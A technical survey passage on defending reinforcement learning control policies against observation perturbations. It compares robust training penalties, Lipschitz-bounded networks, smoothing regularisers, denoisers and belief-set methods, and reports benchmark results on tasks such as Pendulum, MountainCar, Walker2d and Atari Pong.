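Even 2,328 attackers probably didn't find the worst case, so the true worst-case returns are likely to be lower than those in the table. Robust Sarsa, which doesn't plan ahead, was the strongest attack in 13 of the 24 combinations of method and task. An ideal planning attacker would do at least as much damage, so the SA-RL and PA-AD attackers must have fallen short of that ideal in those 13 combinations.

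The averages also leave out some failures, because Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the episodes. Under Robust Sarsa, RaC-Radial scored 4,849 on Walker2d with a standard deviation of 2,002. If each episode had returned either about 5,000 or, when the robot fell, about 300, this spread would mean that the robot fell in 24% of the episodes, and the ordinary mean would be only about 3,900.

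### Why the original results differ

The original SA experiments cover two of these tasks with the same budgets. Zhang and colleagues trained one set of policies with the gradient search and another with output bounds.

| | Original, gradient search | Original, output bounds | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, nominal | 3,523 | 3,704 | 3,555 |
| Hopper, worst attack | 1,403 | 1,224 | 1,129 |
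| Walker2d, nominal | 4,912 | 4,487 | 6,129 |
| Walker2d, worst attack | 2,468 | 2,076 | 401 |

The results for Hopper agree fairly well, but on Walker2d the worst return fell from more than 2,000 to 401. Training length and network size don't explain this, because both teams trained for two million steps and used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

New kinds of attack explain only part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests before SA-RL and PA-AD existed, but they did use Robust Sarsa. The 2026 test tried far more settings for that attack, which alone reduced the return to 803.

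The two teams also averaged differently. The original figures are ordinary means, while the 401 is an interquartile mean with a standard deviation of 2,097. If episodes had returned either about 6,100 or about 400, the ordinary mean would be roughly 1,300, which would account for a large part of the gap.

The policies probably differed too. The 2026 policy earned at least 1,200 points more with correct readings, so it may have sacrificed less nominal return for robustness. Andam and colleagues selected policies by nominal return, discarded those that did poorly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, and then reported the one with the best return in the full test. They tried SA weights up to 0.1, while Zhang and colleagues tried weights up to 1. If both programs scale the penalty the same way, the later search left out the strongest penalties.

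Choosing the best policy after seeing its test results also makes the reported returns too optimistic. An engineer might match them by training many policies and attacking the promising ones, but a single training run would usually do worse. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues instead reported the median policy of 11 training runs, which better indicates what one run will produce. On InvertedPendulum, a task much like CartPole with a continuous force, the median SA policy kept the full return of 1,000 under every attack when trained with output bounds. The worst return was 423 when SA training used the gradient search instead, and 92 with ordinary DDPG.

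RADIAL's lead over SA was also smaller than one would expect from Oikarinen and colleagues' report that their policies consistently outperformed earlier methods. In the 2026 test, RADIAL's worst return was higher than SA's on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but lower on Hopper. Xu and colleagues warn that penalties of this kind may not reliably improve the worst case in continuous control, and the results for SA and RADIAL on Walker2d are consistent with that warning.

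### The cost of robustness

Whether a robust policy is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. On Walker2d, RaC-Radial scored 544 points lower than SA with correct readings and 4,243 higher under the worst attack. If each episode is either free of errors or fully attacked, RaC-Radial has the higher average once attacks affect more than 11% of episodes. On Hopper, it scored 938 points lower with correct readings and 359 higher under the worst attack, so attacks would have to affect more than 72% of episodes for it to have the higher average.

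Robust training can raise or lower the nominal return. On Humanoid, SA policies earned between 6,400 and 6,600 points with correct readings, compared with 5,271 for PPO. Zhang and colleagues trained each method at least 15 times and found the same advantage across runs. Humanoid has 376 readings and is difficult to learn, so the penalty may help by discouraging needlessly abrupt responses. In the Atari game Freeway, training with SA and output bounds lowered DQN's score from 34 points to 30. The resulting policy still scored 30 under attack, while ordinary DQN scored 0.

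The extra computing time depends mainly on the network. For Atari games, Zhang and colleagues needed about 15 hours to train an ordinary DQN policy, 40 hours with a gradient search for the penalty and 50 hours with output bounds. Oikarinen and colleagues reported that training with RADIAL took two to ten times less computation than with SA. RADIAL did not have this advantage with the small networks in the 2026 test, where SA took 2.2 hours, RADIAL 2.4 and RaC-Radial 3.0. Testing took much more computation than training, with about 1,382 CPU-hours needed to attack one policy with all 2,328 attackers.

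### Protection against other kinds of error

The SA, RADIAL and RaC experiments all use L-infinity budgets, although the penalties would also work with other sets of errors. Training for one norm gives only partial protection against another, because a larger L2 error or a broken sensor can change a single reading far more than the training budget allowed.

Training against bounded perturbations covers Gaussian noise only if the noise's standard deviation, σ, is well below the bound. For example, suppose the bound is 0.15. With σ = 0.05, the noise in all 17 of HalfCheetah's observation dimensions stays within ±0.15 on about 95% of steps. With σ = 0.15, this happens on fewer than 0.2% of steps.

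Zhang and colleagues also tested their SA policies with random errors within the training budget. On Hopper and Walker2d, policies trained with output bounds lost almost no return. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, random errors lowered the return of ordinary DDPG from −4.4 to −8.7 and that of the SA policy from −5.2 to −9.9. The strongest attack lowered them to −27.9 and −12.4. On this task, SA training therefore greatly reduced the damage from the attack but gave no protection against random errors.

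A policy that is robust at one budget may not be robust at another, even within the same norm. Schott and colleagues started from a trained SAC policy for HalfCheetah and trained it further under L2 attacks. Policies trained at one fixed budget did well at that budget but lost much of the benefit when the test errors were considerably smaller or larger. Drawing a new budget at random during training protected policies across a wider range of budgets. Training with their reward-preserving attacks, with α = 0.6, worked better still at every budget tested and preserved more of the nominal return. The tests used one-step gradient attacks like those in training, so the policies might do worse against an attacker that plans ahead.

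On images, robust training can increase the damage from changes outside the budget. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness (2023)* tested SA and RADIAL policies on Atari frames with altered brightness and contrast, rotation, and compression-like artefacts. Ordinary policies withstood these changes better than the robustly trained ones. Zhang and colleagues trained their SA policies with a budget of 1/255 per pixel, whereas brightening a frame by a tenth of the full scale changes most pixels by about 25 times that.

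## Networks with limited sensitivity

The training penalties act only on the states a policy visits during training, and only as far as the optimiser succeeds. A designer can instead build the network so that its output can't change faster than a chosen rate relative to its input, whatever weights training produces. The limit holds for every reading, including those that never occurred in training.

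### Lipschitz constants

A function f has an L2 Lipschitz bound of γ if

$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert_2\le\gamma\,\lVert x-y\rVert_2$$

for all inputs x and y. The smallest such γ is its L2 Lipschitz constant. Measuring both sides with the L-infinity norm gives the L-infinity constant.

For a policy with one action, the L2 constant is the largest Euclidean length of its gradient, and the L-infinity constant is the largest sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The linear Pendulum policy has weights (1, 8, 2), so its L2 constant is √69 ≈ 8.3 and its L-infinity constant is 11. Multiplying them by 0.1 gives the largest torque changes found earlier, 0.83 and 1.1.

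A neural network alternates weight matrices with simple activation functions, such as max(0, x), whose outputs never differ by more than their inputs. A matrix W can lengthen a difference by at most its *spectral norm* ‖W‖, which is its largest singular value. The effects of the layers multiply, so

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\le\lVert W_L\rVert\cdots\lVert W_2\rVert\,\lVert W_1\rVert .$$

The two-neuron network from the discussion of output bounds computes the torque u = max(0, x + 0.2) − 2 max(0, x). Its first layer passes the reading to both neurons with a weight of 1, so its norm is √(1 + 1) = 1.41. The second layer has weights of 1 and −2, so its norm is √(1 + 4) = 2.24. The product of the norms is 3.16, so the bound allows an error of 0.1 in the reading to change the torque by up to 0.32. But the slope of the torque is always 0, 1 or −1, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1 and the torque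 can change by at most 0.1.

The product is too high because it is calculated as if the first layer's output moved in the direction to which the second layer is most sensitive. Here an error raises both neurons together, but the second layer subtracts one from the other.

Computing the exact constant is impractical for large networks, so a common compromise is to bound the slope only around the current observation. According to *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning policies with some weights removed, this local bound is often much tighter than the product of layer norms. But it has to be recomputed for every state.

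Scaling the readings also changes the bound on a policy's sensitivity. *TACO* (2025), a training method for acrobatic drones, limits the norm of each of L layers to k, so the bound on the whole policy is $k^L$ times the norms of the input and output scaling. If a MountainCar policy divides the velocity by 0.07 before passing it to a network with a bound of 1, the policy's output can change by up to about 14 times the change in the raw velocity.

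### Spectral, Cayley and Sandwich layers

Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which gives the layer a norm of 1. For example, singular values of 2 and 0.5 become 1 and 0.25. After three such layers, a signal along the weaker direction can shrink to 1/64 of its size. The network therefore usually responds far less strongly than its bound permits.

A Cayley layer avoids this shrinkage by using an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. Training adjusts an unrestricted square matrix P, and the layer computes its weights from

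$$A=P-P^{\top},\qquad W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

For example, if A has 0.5 and −0.5 off the diagonal, W is a rotation by 53 degrees. Any other P also gives an orthogonal matrix, so the optimiser can't break the limit. The bound for the whole network can still be loose, because it does not account for how the activations interact with the weights.

Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, introduced the Sandwich layer, which places an activation σ between two matrices:

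$$g(x)=\sqrt2\,A^{\top}\Psi\,\sigma\bigl(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bx+b\bigr).$$

The rows of the combined matrix [A B] are orthogonal and have length 1, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. The whole layer has a bound of 1, although its individual weight matrices can have larger norms. Multiplying the network's input and output by √γ sets its bound to γ.

The condition behind these layers assumes that each activation's slope lies between 0 and 1. In the two-neuron network, the slope of the torque is s₁ − 2s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two activations. This lies between −2 and 1, and the condition gives a bound of 2. That bound is tighter than 3.16 but still above the true constant, because it includes the case in which only the second neuron is active, which the network's biases rule out.

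Wang and Manchester compared the layers by fitting a square wave, which jumps between 0 and 1 much as a policy switches between two actions. With a bound of 10, the steepest slope they found was 64.5% of the bound for orthogonal layers and 94% for Sandwich layers. For a Sandwich network with a bound of 1, the usual formula, which multiplies the layer norms, would have given 65.9, overstating the network's sensitivity by a factor of about 66.

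*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) later compared six kinds of bounded network on classification tasks. Sandwich networks were significantly more accurate than the other five, with an average rank of 2.0, compared with 3.4 for orthogonal networks. *LipKernel* (2024) notes that Sandwich layers treat opposite edges of an image as adjacent, and that the original code accepts only images whose width is a power of two. Neither limitation affects Pendulum, where the observation is three readings, not an image.

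### A bounded policy for Pendulum

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained ordinary and Sandwich policies with PPO. The networks had four layers and about the same number of trainable weights. For each Lipschitz bound, they trained ten policies and tested them from 1,024 random starting states. The pendulum task used Gymnasium's reward but limited the motor's torque to 1 N m.

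With correct readings, the ordinary policy returned −153 and the policy with a bound of 4 returned −157. The attacker could then add an error with an L2 norm of up to 0.11 at each step. Because the simulator was differentiable, the attack could follow the gradient of the reward itself and optimise over 50 steps at a time, unlike the one-step gradient attacks. The ordinary policy could not keep the pendulum upright, but the bounded one could, with small oscillations. The result was the same when the readings arrived 0.1 seconds late.

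If the network received unscaled readings and output the torque directly, a bound of 4 limits the change in torque to 4 × 0.11 = 0.44 N m, less than half of what the motor can apply. The ordinary policy had sharp boundaries where the torque switched from one extreme to the other, so a small error near a boundary could reverse the torque.

A sensitivity bound of 3 harmed control even without errors. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the task, since the best swing-up policy needs sharp switches. To move the torque from −1 to 1, the readings have to change by at least 0.5 with a bound of 4 and at least 0.67 with a bound of 3.

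Holding the rod upright also requires a minimum sensitivity. On Gymnasium's Pendulum, gravity accelerates a slightly leaning rod by 15 rad/s² per radian of lean, and the motor supplies 3 rad/s² per newton metre, so the torque must change by more than 5 N m per radian to bring the rod back. A network that maps raw readings to torque in newton metres needs a bound above 5, so the value of 4 is too low for Gymnasium's version.

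The Pendulum experiment is strong evidence that a bound can help with little drawback, but it tested only L2 attacks and delays. It also did not compare Sandwich networks with policies trained by SA or RADIAL, which might have resisted the same attack.

### Pong and the choice of layer

For Atari Pong, Barbara and colleagues compared ordinary convolutional networks with four kinds of bounded layer, training four policies for each bound. They increased the perturbation until the policy's average score fell below zero, meaning that it lost. The perturbation sizes appear to be in grey levels out of 255. The measured constant in the table is the largest sensitivity that a gradient search found, so the true constant may be higher.

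| Policy | L2 bound | Measured constant | Score without errors | Uniform noise needed to win | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral | 10 | 2.8 | −19.4 | – | – | – |
| Cayley | 10 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Spectral | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
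| Cayley | 100 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 54.0 | 0.76 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

At a bound of 10, the spectrally normalised policy used only 28% of the permitted sensitivity and never learned to win. The Sandwich policy kept nearly the full score and withstood L2 attacks more than ten times as large as those that beat the ordinary policy. It also withstood L-infinity attacks over five times as large and random noise almost twice as large.

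A tight bound does not fully explain these results. The Cayley policy came closer to its bound than the Sandwich policy but did worse on every test. Barbara and colleagues suggest that Sandwich layers can represent a wider range of functions within the same limit. The spectral and Sandwich policies with a bound of 100 had almost the same measured constant, but beating the Sandwich policy took an L2 attack twice as large. The constant describes only a network's most sensitive point, which a policy may rarely reach during a game.

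The L2 and L-infinity attacks were designed to change the policy's output as much as possible at each step, without accounting for later steps. A learned attacker might therefore defeat the bounded policies with smaller errors. Measuring robustness by the error an attack needs to succeed also favours policies that score higher before the attack, which explains part of the weak results for spectral normalisation.

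### SortRL and the L-infinity norm

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) presents SortRL, a method that uses a policy network with an L-infinity bound of 1. Each neuron adds its own biases to its inputs, takes the absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and multiplies them by fixed weights of 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on. This replaces the usual weighted sum, and training adjusts only the biases.

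Suppose a MountainCar neuron receives a scaled position of 0.2 and a scaled velocity of −0.5, and its biases are 0.1 and 0. The sorted absolute values are 0.5 and 0.3, so the output is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.3 = 0.413. If each reading changes by up to 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.091. Adding biases, taking absolute values and sorting never increase the largest change, and the weights add up to less than 1, so the same limit holds through any number of layers.

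The network scores each action, and the policy takes the one with the highest score. An error of ε can lower the best score by at most ε and raise the second-best by at most ε, so the action can't change while the gap between them exceeds 2ε. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), gives the general rule for classifiers. If the Lipschitz constant is L, the chosen class can't change while the error is smaller than the gap divided by 2L under L-infinity, or by √2 L under L2.

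Standard reinforcement learning does not train this network well because each layer subtracts its average output, which drifts as the policy encounters new states. So Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary PPO policy and record 50,000 states with the actions it chooses. They then train the SortRL network to imitate those actions and to keep a gap of 2ε between its two highest scores.

The SortRL experiments used MountainCar, CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing up. A ten-step PGD attack perturbed the normalised observations by up to 0.2 in L-infinity norm. SortRL generally kept more return than its PPO teacher under attack, especially when the perturbations exceeded 0.1. Without perturbations, its return was slightly lower than the teacher's on MountainCar and LunarLander.

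The MountainCar result provides little evidence about how SortRL would perform against an attacker who plans ahead. If the velocity's standard deviation was about 0.03, a normalised error of 0.07 is enough to keep a car in the valley when its policy switches direction at zero velocity. Like SA training for DQN, SortRL can move the point at which the policy switches direction but cannot remove it. The recorded states also come from episodes with correct readings, so SortRL has few examples of how to recover after an attack has pushed the car into an unusual state.

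Nie and colleagues compared SortRL with robust training on Atari. With an L-infinity error of 5/255, SortRL scored 40,905 on RoadRunner, compared with 23,820 for a DQN policy trained with RADIAL. However, SortRL's Atari networks ended in two ordinary layers, which needed interval bounds during training to keep them robust. In a second test with stronger attacks, a version of RADIAL that gradually increased the training budget scored 42,490 at the same error size, compared with 39,924 for SortRL, but SortRL scored higher at 15/255.

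### Applying a bound to other kinds of noise

An L2 bound also limits the effect of L-infinity and L0 errors, because both have limited Euclidean length. If each of d readings changes by at most ε, the length is at most ε√d. If only k readings change, each by at most c, the length is at most c√k. The table compares the resulting limits with the true maximum for the linear Pendulum policy, which has an L2 constant of γ = 8.3 and an L-infinity constant of K = 11. All error sizes are 0.1.

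| Error | Limit from the L2 constant | Limit from the L-infinity constant | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | γε = 0.83 | Kε = 1.1 | 0.83 |
| L-infinity | γε√d = 1.44 | Kε = 1.1 | 1.1 |
| One reading | γc = 0.83 | Kc = 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Two readings | γc√2 = 1.17 | Kc = 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation of the torque | γσ = 0.83 | Kσ = 1.1 | 0.83 |

The dimension factor √d is small for Pendulum but very large for images, so an L2 bound guarantees very little against L-infinity attacks in Pong. The resistance Barbara and colleagues measured in Pong is an experimental result, so a better attack could reduce it.

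Under Gaussian noise, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality gives a limit on the action's standard deviation that does not grow with the number of readings. The average action can still shift if the policy responds unevenly to positive and negative errors, and rare large errors can change the action by more than any fixed amount.

The guarantee is useful for a broken sensor only if the error in its reading is capped. If Pendulum's velocity reading jumps from 0 to 8, a sensitivity bound of 4 allows the torque to change by 32 N m, which no motor in these tests can produce. The torque in Barbara and colleagues' experiment can change by at most 2 N m, so the bound is informative there only when the reading changes by less than 0.5.

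*STA* (2026) uses the same reasoning for driving policies with several sensors. If an attacker delays one sensor, the bound depends only on the difference between that sensor's old and current readings. A pendulum that is upright and nearly motionless changes little in 0.1 seconds, so a bounded policy responds almost correctly to late readings. During the swing-up, the same delay causes a much larger error.

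### Why a small change in action can still be costly

These limits apply to the action at one step, but the return also depends on how that action affects the environment. For example, under the linear Pendulum policy, a slightly larger constant error made the rod fall instead of lean.

A low Lipschitz constant is therefore not enough to protect the return. Robustness to random noise also doesn't require a finite constant. Kresse and Lampert's rounded policies have no finite constant because they jump between levels, yet they matched or beat ordinary policies under high noise.

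For policies that draw random actions, a bound on the network's sensitivity does not directly bound the change in action probabilities. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) notes that earlier work had not examined this relation in detail. Suppose an observation error moves the mean torque by 0.4. The total variation distance between the torque distributions with and without the error is 0.31 if their standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.95 if it is 0.1. The theory linking smooth policies to return uses this distance, so the same network can have very different guarantees depending on the standard deviation.

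### Smoother policies in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work aims to stop robots from trembling, which wears out motors even when the robot completes its task. *LipsNet*, introduced in 2023, limits the network's local slope while it runs, which requires computing a gradient for every action. In *LipsNet++*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead penalise steep slopes during training and add a trainable filter that suppresses the frequencies at which noise dominates. They report the best noise robustness and smoothness among the methods they tested.

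A single sensitivity limit for all states can be too strict where the policy has to switch actions and too loose elsewhere. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) notes that different regions need different limits and that setting them all by hand is infeasible. The method it builds on, L2C2, penalises the largest ratio of action change to state change among points near the robot's path. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) similarly criticises earlier humanoid controllers for typically using the same limit in every direction.

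Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that penalising differences between consecutive actions can be enough for smooth control. Their method, CATS, starts with no penalty and increases it steadily, so the policy first learns the task and then becomes smoother. They prove that the penalty also makes actions more similar across different states that can lead to the same next state. On average, the squared difference between those actions is at most twice that between consecutive actions.

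The tests added uniform noise of up to half of each reading's standard deviation to the policies' observations. The table gives the return without noise, then at the highest noise level. ASAP, from *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), pulls each action toward the average action over the states that could have followed the previous state.

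| Method | Hopper, PPO | Hopper, SAC | Walker2d, PPO | Walker2d, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 2,658 / 1,343 | 2,656 / 1,114 | 3,510 / 1,652 | 4,189 / 2,902 |
| LipsNet++ | 1,878 / 1,228 | 2,570 / 1,384 | 2,344 / 2,109 | 4,419 / 3,692 |
| ASAP | 2,780 / 1,343 | 3,014 / 1,427 | 3,754 / 2,079 | 4,466 / 2,987 |
| CATS | 3,002 / 1,743 | 3,046 / 1,846 | 4,071 / 2,427 | 4,714 / 3,583 |

CATS had the highest return in most columns, but many of the smaller differences are uncertain because the 95% intervals often extended several hundred points either side. On Pendulum with PPO, LipsNet++ returned −671, compared with −218 without smoothing and −184 with CATS. With SAC, all three returned between −148 and −150. The poor PPO result may reflect how LipsNet++ interacts with that algorithm or its settings, since Ahn and colleagues tried only eight combinations of settings designed for other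 tasks.

These tests used random noise rather than adversarial perturbations, and CATS limits sensitivity only along the paths that states normally follow. On Pendulum, the cosine and sine readings along those paths always match an angle, so CATS does not limit sensitivity to pairs that match no angle. An attacker who can falsify the two readings independently could exploit this gap. A Sandwich network's sensitivity bound still applies to such pairs.

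The older results with Sandwich layers and SortRL remain relevant because Ahn and colleagues did not test either method, and the comparison by Andam and colleagues, which used 2,328 attackers, included only policies with ordinary networks. Barbara and colleagues left open whether a network with limited sensitivity could replace adversarial training or should be combined with it. Attacking both kinds of policy on Pendulum with the same learned attackers would help answer that question.

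The layers have become easier to use. *Orthogonium* (2026) is an open software library that includes orthogonal and Sandwich layers, and *LipNeXt* (2026) extends L2-bounded image classifiers to billions of weights. Transformers are harder to bound because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified against errors as large as convolutional networks can handle.

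## Using past observations to correct the present one

Limiting a policy's sensitivity to its observations does not correct errors in them. If MountainCar's velocity reading has the wrong sign, the right one can often be recovered from earlier observations, because the car's motion follows known equations that allow only a few states to follow from the previous ones.

### What the dynamics rule out

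In both versions of MountainCar, according to the Farama Foundation, the next position is the current position plus the new velocity:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+v_{t+1}.$$

Two successive positions therefore give the exact velocity, except when the car hits the wall and stops abruptly. Suppose the car moves from −0.500 to −0.512 while a broken sensor reports a velocity of +0.012. A policy that pushes in the reported direction of motion would push right and slow the car. A program that subtracts the positions finds the true velocity, −0.012, and keeps pushing left.

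The mismatch shows that a sensor is wrong, but not which one. Gravity can help identify the faulty sensor, because its pull depends on the car's position. The program can use its last action and the reported position to calculate how much the velocity should have changed. If the position sensor fails, the program can use the same relation to estimate the position from correct velocities.

Estimating velocity from the difference between two positions works against L0 errors, which leave some readings correct. Under an L-infinity limit, both positions can be wrong. With the scaled budget of 0.03 from the test protocol, each position can be off by 0.027, so their difference can be off by 0.054. That is about 26 times the largest error in the velocity reading itself, so the program would do better to use that reading. It needs a longer history of observations to improve on it.

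### Random noise and consistent attackers

A longer history helps more against random noise than against an attacker. Suppose each position reading has a Gaussian error with σ = 0.01. Subtracting two successive readings gives a velocity estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 0.014, a fifth of the car's top speed. Fitting a line through 11 successive positions, after correcting for the known effects of the engine and gravity, lowers the standard deviation to about 0.001. An attacker who can shift each position by up to 0.01 can lower the first five readings and raise the last five, which changes the fitted velocity by 0.0027. With 41 positions, the standard deviation under noise falls to 0.00013, but the attacker can still cause an error of 0.0007.

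Engineers usually do this averaging with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the equations of motion and then moves the prediction part of the way toward the new reading. The method assumes that the errors have a mean of zero. If a velocity sensor always reads 0.01 too high, the average of a hundred readings is also 0.01 too high.

Past observations can reveal a constant offset in some tasks but not in others. In MountainCar, the effect of gravity depends on the car's position, so a shifted position reading eventually conflicts with the car's observed motion. In CartPole, the cart and pole move the same way everywhere on the track, so no sequence of readings can reveal a constant offset in the cart's position.

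An attacker can also make the sequence of false readings obey the dynamics. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, do this by choosing a false starting state and simulating the environment from there, using the policy's real actions. In Pendulum, the attacker could simulate a rod that leans left while the real one leans right. The policy would balance the simulated rod and push the real one over, even though every observation would follow from the one before.

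Remaining undetected limits what the attacker can do. Suppose an episode starts in state A one third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time. An attacker who always reports the opposite state deceives the victim in every episode, but A then appears twice as often as it should. To keep the frequencies right, the attacker can report B in every episode that starts in A, but report A in only half of the episodes that start in B. This deceives the victim in two thirds of all episodes.

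Franzmeyer and colleagues tested learned attacks that keep false observations consistent with the agent's history on CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah, using a detector with a 3% false alarm rate. The detector almost always caught conventional attacks but rarely caught the consistent ones. When nobody acted on the alarms, conventional attacks did more damage than consistent ones. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar attack for images, which generates false frames that fit the agent's history.

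A small per-step budget makes it harder for an attacker to keep false readings consistent with the system's dynamics, especially if the system is unstable. If the simulated rod starts near upright, 0.01 radians from the real one and with the same velocity, the gap between them grows tenfold in about 15 steps because both receive the same torque. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 then has to report a movement that the dynamics do not allow, which a defence that stores earlier readings can detect.

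### Recurrent policies and denoisers

The simplest way to use history is to let the policy learn how. A recurrent policy keeps a memory h, which it updates at each step before choosing an action:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},\,o_t,\,a_{t-1}),\qquad a_t=\pi(h_t).$$

A network with access to past observations could learn to estimate velocity in MountainCar by subtracting successive positions. Training on correct readings doesn't teach it to do this, because the observation already includes the velocity, so training has to include wrong velocities. ATLA, which trains the policy against a learned attacker, also has a recurrent version. The one recurrent DQN policy that Russo and Proutiere tested on MountainCar lost less performance than the non-recurrent ones.

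Xiong and colleagues instead leave a finished policy unchanged and place two recurrent networks in front of it. Each is an autoencoder, which compresses a sequence of observations and then reconstructs it. The *detector* learns to reconstruct normal sequences, so it reconstructs unusual ones badly. It raises an alarm when

$$\lVert o_t-o'_t\rVert_\infty>C,$$

where o′ is the reconstruction and C is a threshold. After an alarm, the *denoiser* replaces the observation with its own estimate of the correct one. It learns from recorded observations and copies perturbed by two gradient attacks, so the robot never has to fall during training.

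The table gives the results for PPO policies. "Worst" is the lowest mean return under four attacks, including one by a learned attacker and one by an attacker that plans ahead.

| Task | No defence, worst | Denoiser, nominal | Denoiser, worst | ATLA, nominal | ATLA, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 217 | 3,201 | 2,615 | 3,220 | 1,761 |
| Walker2d | −38 | 3,980 | 1,393 | 3,819 | 1,430 |
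| HalfCheetah | 274 | 7,634 | 3,765 | 6,294 | 4,617 |
| Ant | −351 | 5,538 | 1,042 | 5,313 | 3,765 |
| Humanoid | 396 | 4,429 | 1,695 | 4,108 | 2,719 |

The denoiser performed much better than no defence and lowered the nominal return by at most 5%. Its worst return was higher than ATLA's only on Hopper. Xiong and colleagues count five wins in ten comparisons, but four of those wins come from policies trained with TD3, a successor to DDPG, whereas ATLA trains with PPO.

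These attackers also did not know about the detector and denoiser. When Xiong and colleagues attacked the whole system, the return fell by up to 28%, but in 23 of 40 cases it rose, once by 63%. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the original attack, so a rise means the search for a stronger attack failed. The true worst-case return is therefore probably lower than in either test.

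Newer denoisers use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic data in many small steps. Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, remove noise from the perturbed observation using the last action and the previous state estimates as a guide. They average 50 samples for each estimate. Early mistakes can spoil later estimates, so they train the model to work from its own previous outputs over several steps. The method works with policies that output continuous actions, and it can also fill in missing readings. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) combines a diffusion denoiser with SAC on simulated walking robots whose observations contain only positions or only velocities, plus zero-mean Gaussian noise. Its tests don't cover errors chosen to mislead the policy.

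Constant offsets need a different approach. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that an offset cancels when one observation is subtracted from the next. Its method, FORL, gives a diffusion model only these changes and the actions, and the model generates states that could explain them. If a robot in a maze moves north for three steps and is then blocked, it must have started three steps south of a wall. Several places may fit, so FORL also forecasts the current offset from the offsets in earlier episodes and uses the forecast to choose among the possible states.

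In a large maze with continuous actions, the uncorrected policy averaged a normalised score of 3.5. Forecasting the offset and then applying DMBP raised this to 12.1, and FORL raised it to 38.8. In a simulated kitchen, the gain was much smaller, from 13.8 to 21.3. The forecasts require occasional measurements of the true offset. Without those measurements, the diffusion model alone still scored about two and a half times as high as the uncorrected policy.

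### Tracking every possible state

A denoiser gives the policy one estimate, which may be wrong. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) instead keeps the set M of all states consistent with the history, called the *belief*. Let B(ŝ) be the set of all states within the budget of the reading ŝ. In a later version by Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, each step has three parts.

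*Filter.* The agent discards the states that could not have produced the new reading:

$$M'_t=M_t\cap B(\hat s_t).$$

*Choose.* For each action, it finds the lowest Q-value over the remaining states, and it takes the action for which this worst value is highest:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\ \min_{m\in M'_t}Q(m,a).$$

*Propagate.* It replaces each remaining state with the states that can follow it:

$$M_{t+1}=\{s' : P(s'\mid m,a_t)>0\ \text{for some}\ m\in M'_t\}.$$

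If the model of the dynamics is correct and the attacker respects the budget, the true state never leaves the set.

Discrete MountainCar shows how past observations can counter the velocity error of 0.0021 that held the car in the valley. Suppose the first position reading is −0.500, with an error of up to 0.027. The car always starts at rest, so after one push to the right its velocity must lie between 0.0006 and 0.0010. The true velocity is 0.0008, but the attacker reports −0.0013 to make the car appear to roll left. With an error of up to 0.0021, that reading is consistent with velocities from −0.0034 to 0.0008. Combining the two ranges narrows the possible velocities to between 0.0006 and 0.0008, so the agent can infer that the car is moving right.

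The choice is harder when the set contains states that call for opposite actions. Suppose the car may be rolling left or right, with these Q-values:

| Action | If rolling left | If rolling right | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | −60 | −90 | −90 |
| Coast | −75 | −74 | −75 |
| Push right | −88 | −62 | −88 |

The agent coasts. If the set is just as wide at every later step, it keeps coasting and never reaches the flag.

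Sun and Zheng also use the worst case in training. The ordinary target for a Q-value is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Theirs uses the best worst-case value,

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\min_{m}Q(m,a'),$$

where m ranges over the states the agent will consider possible at the next step. This update need not converge. They do bound the resulting loss of value, but the bound contains a factor of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², which is 19,900 at γ = 0.99, and it also grows with the number of states.

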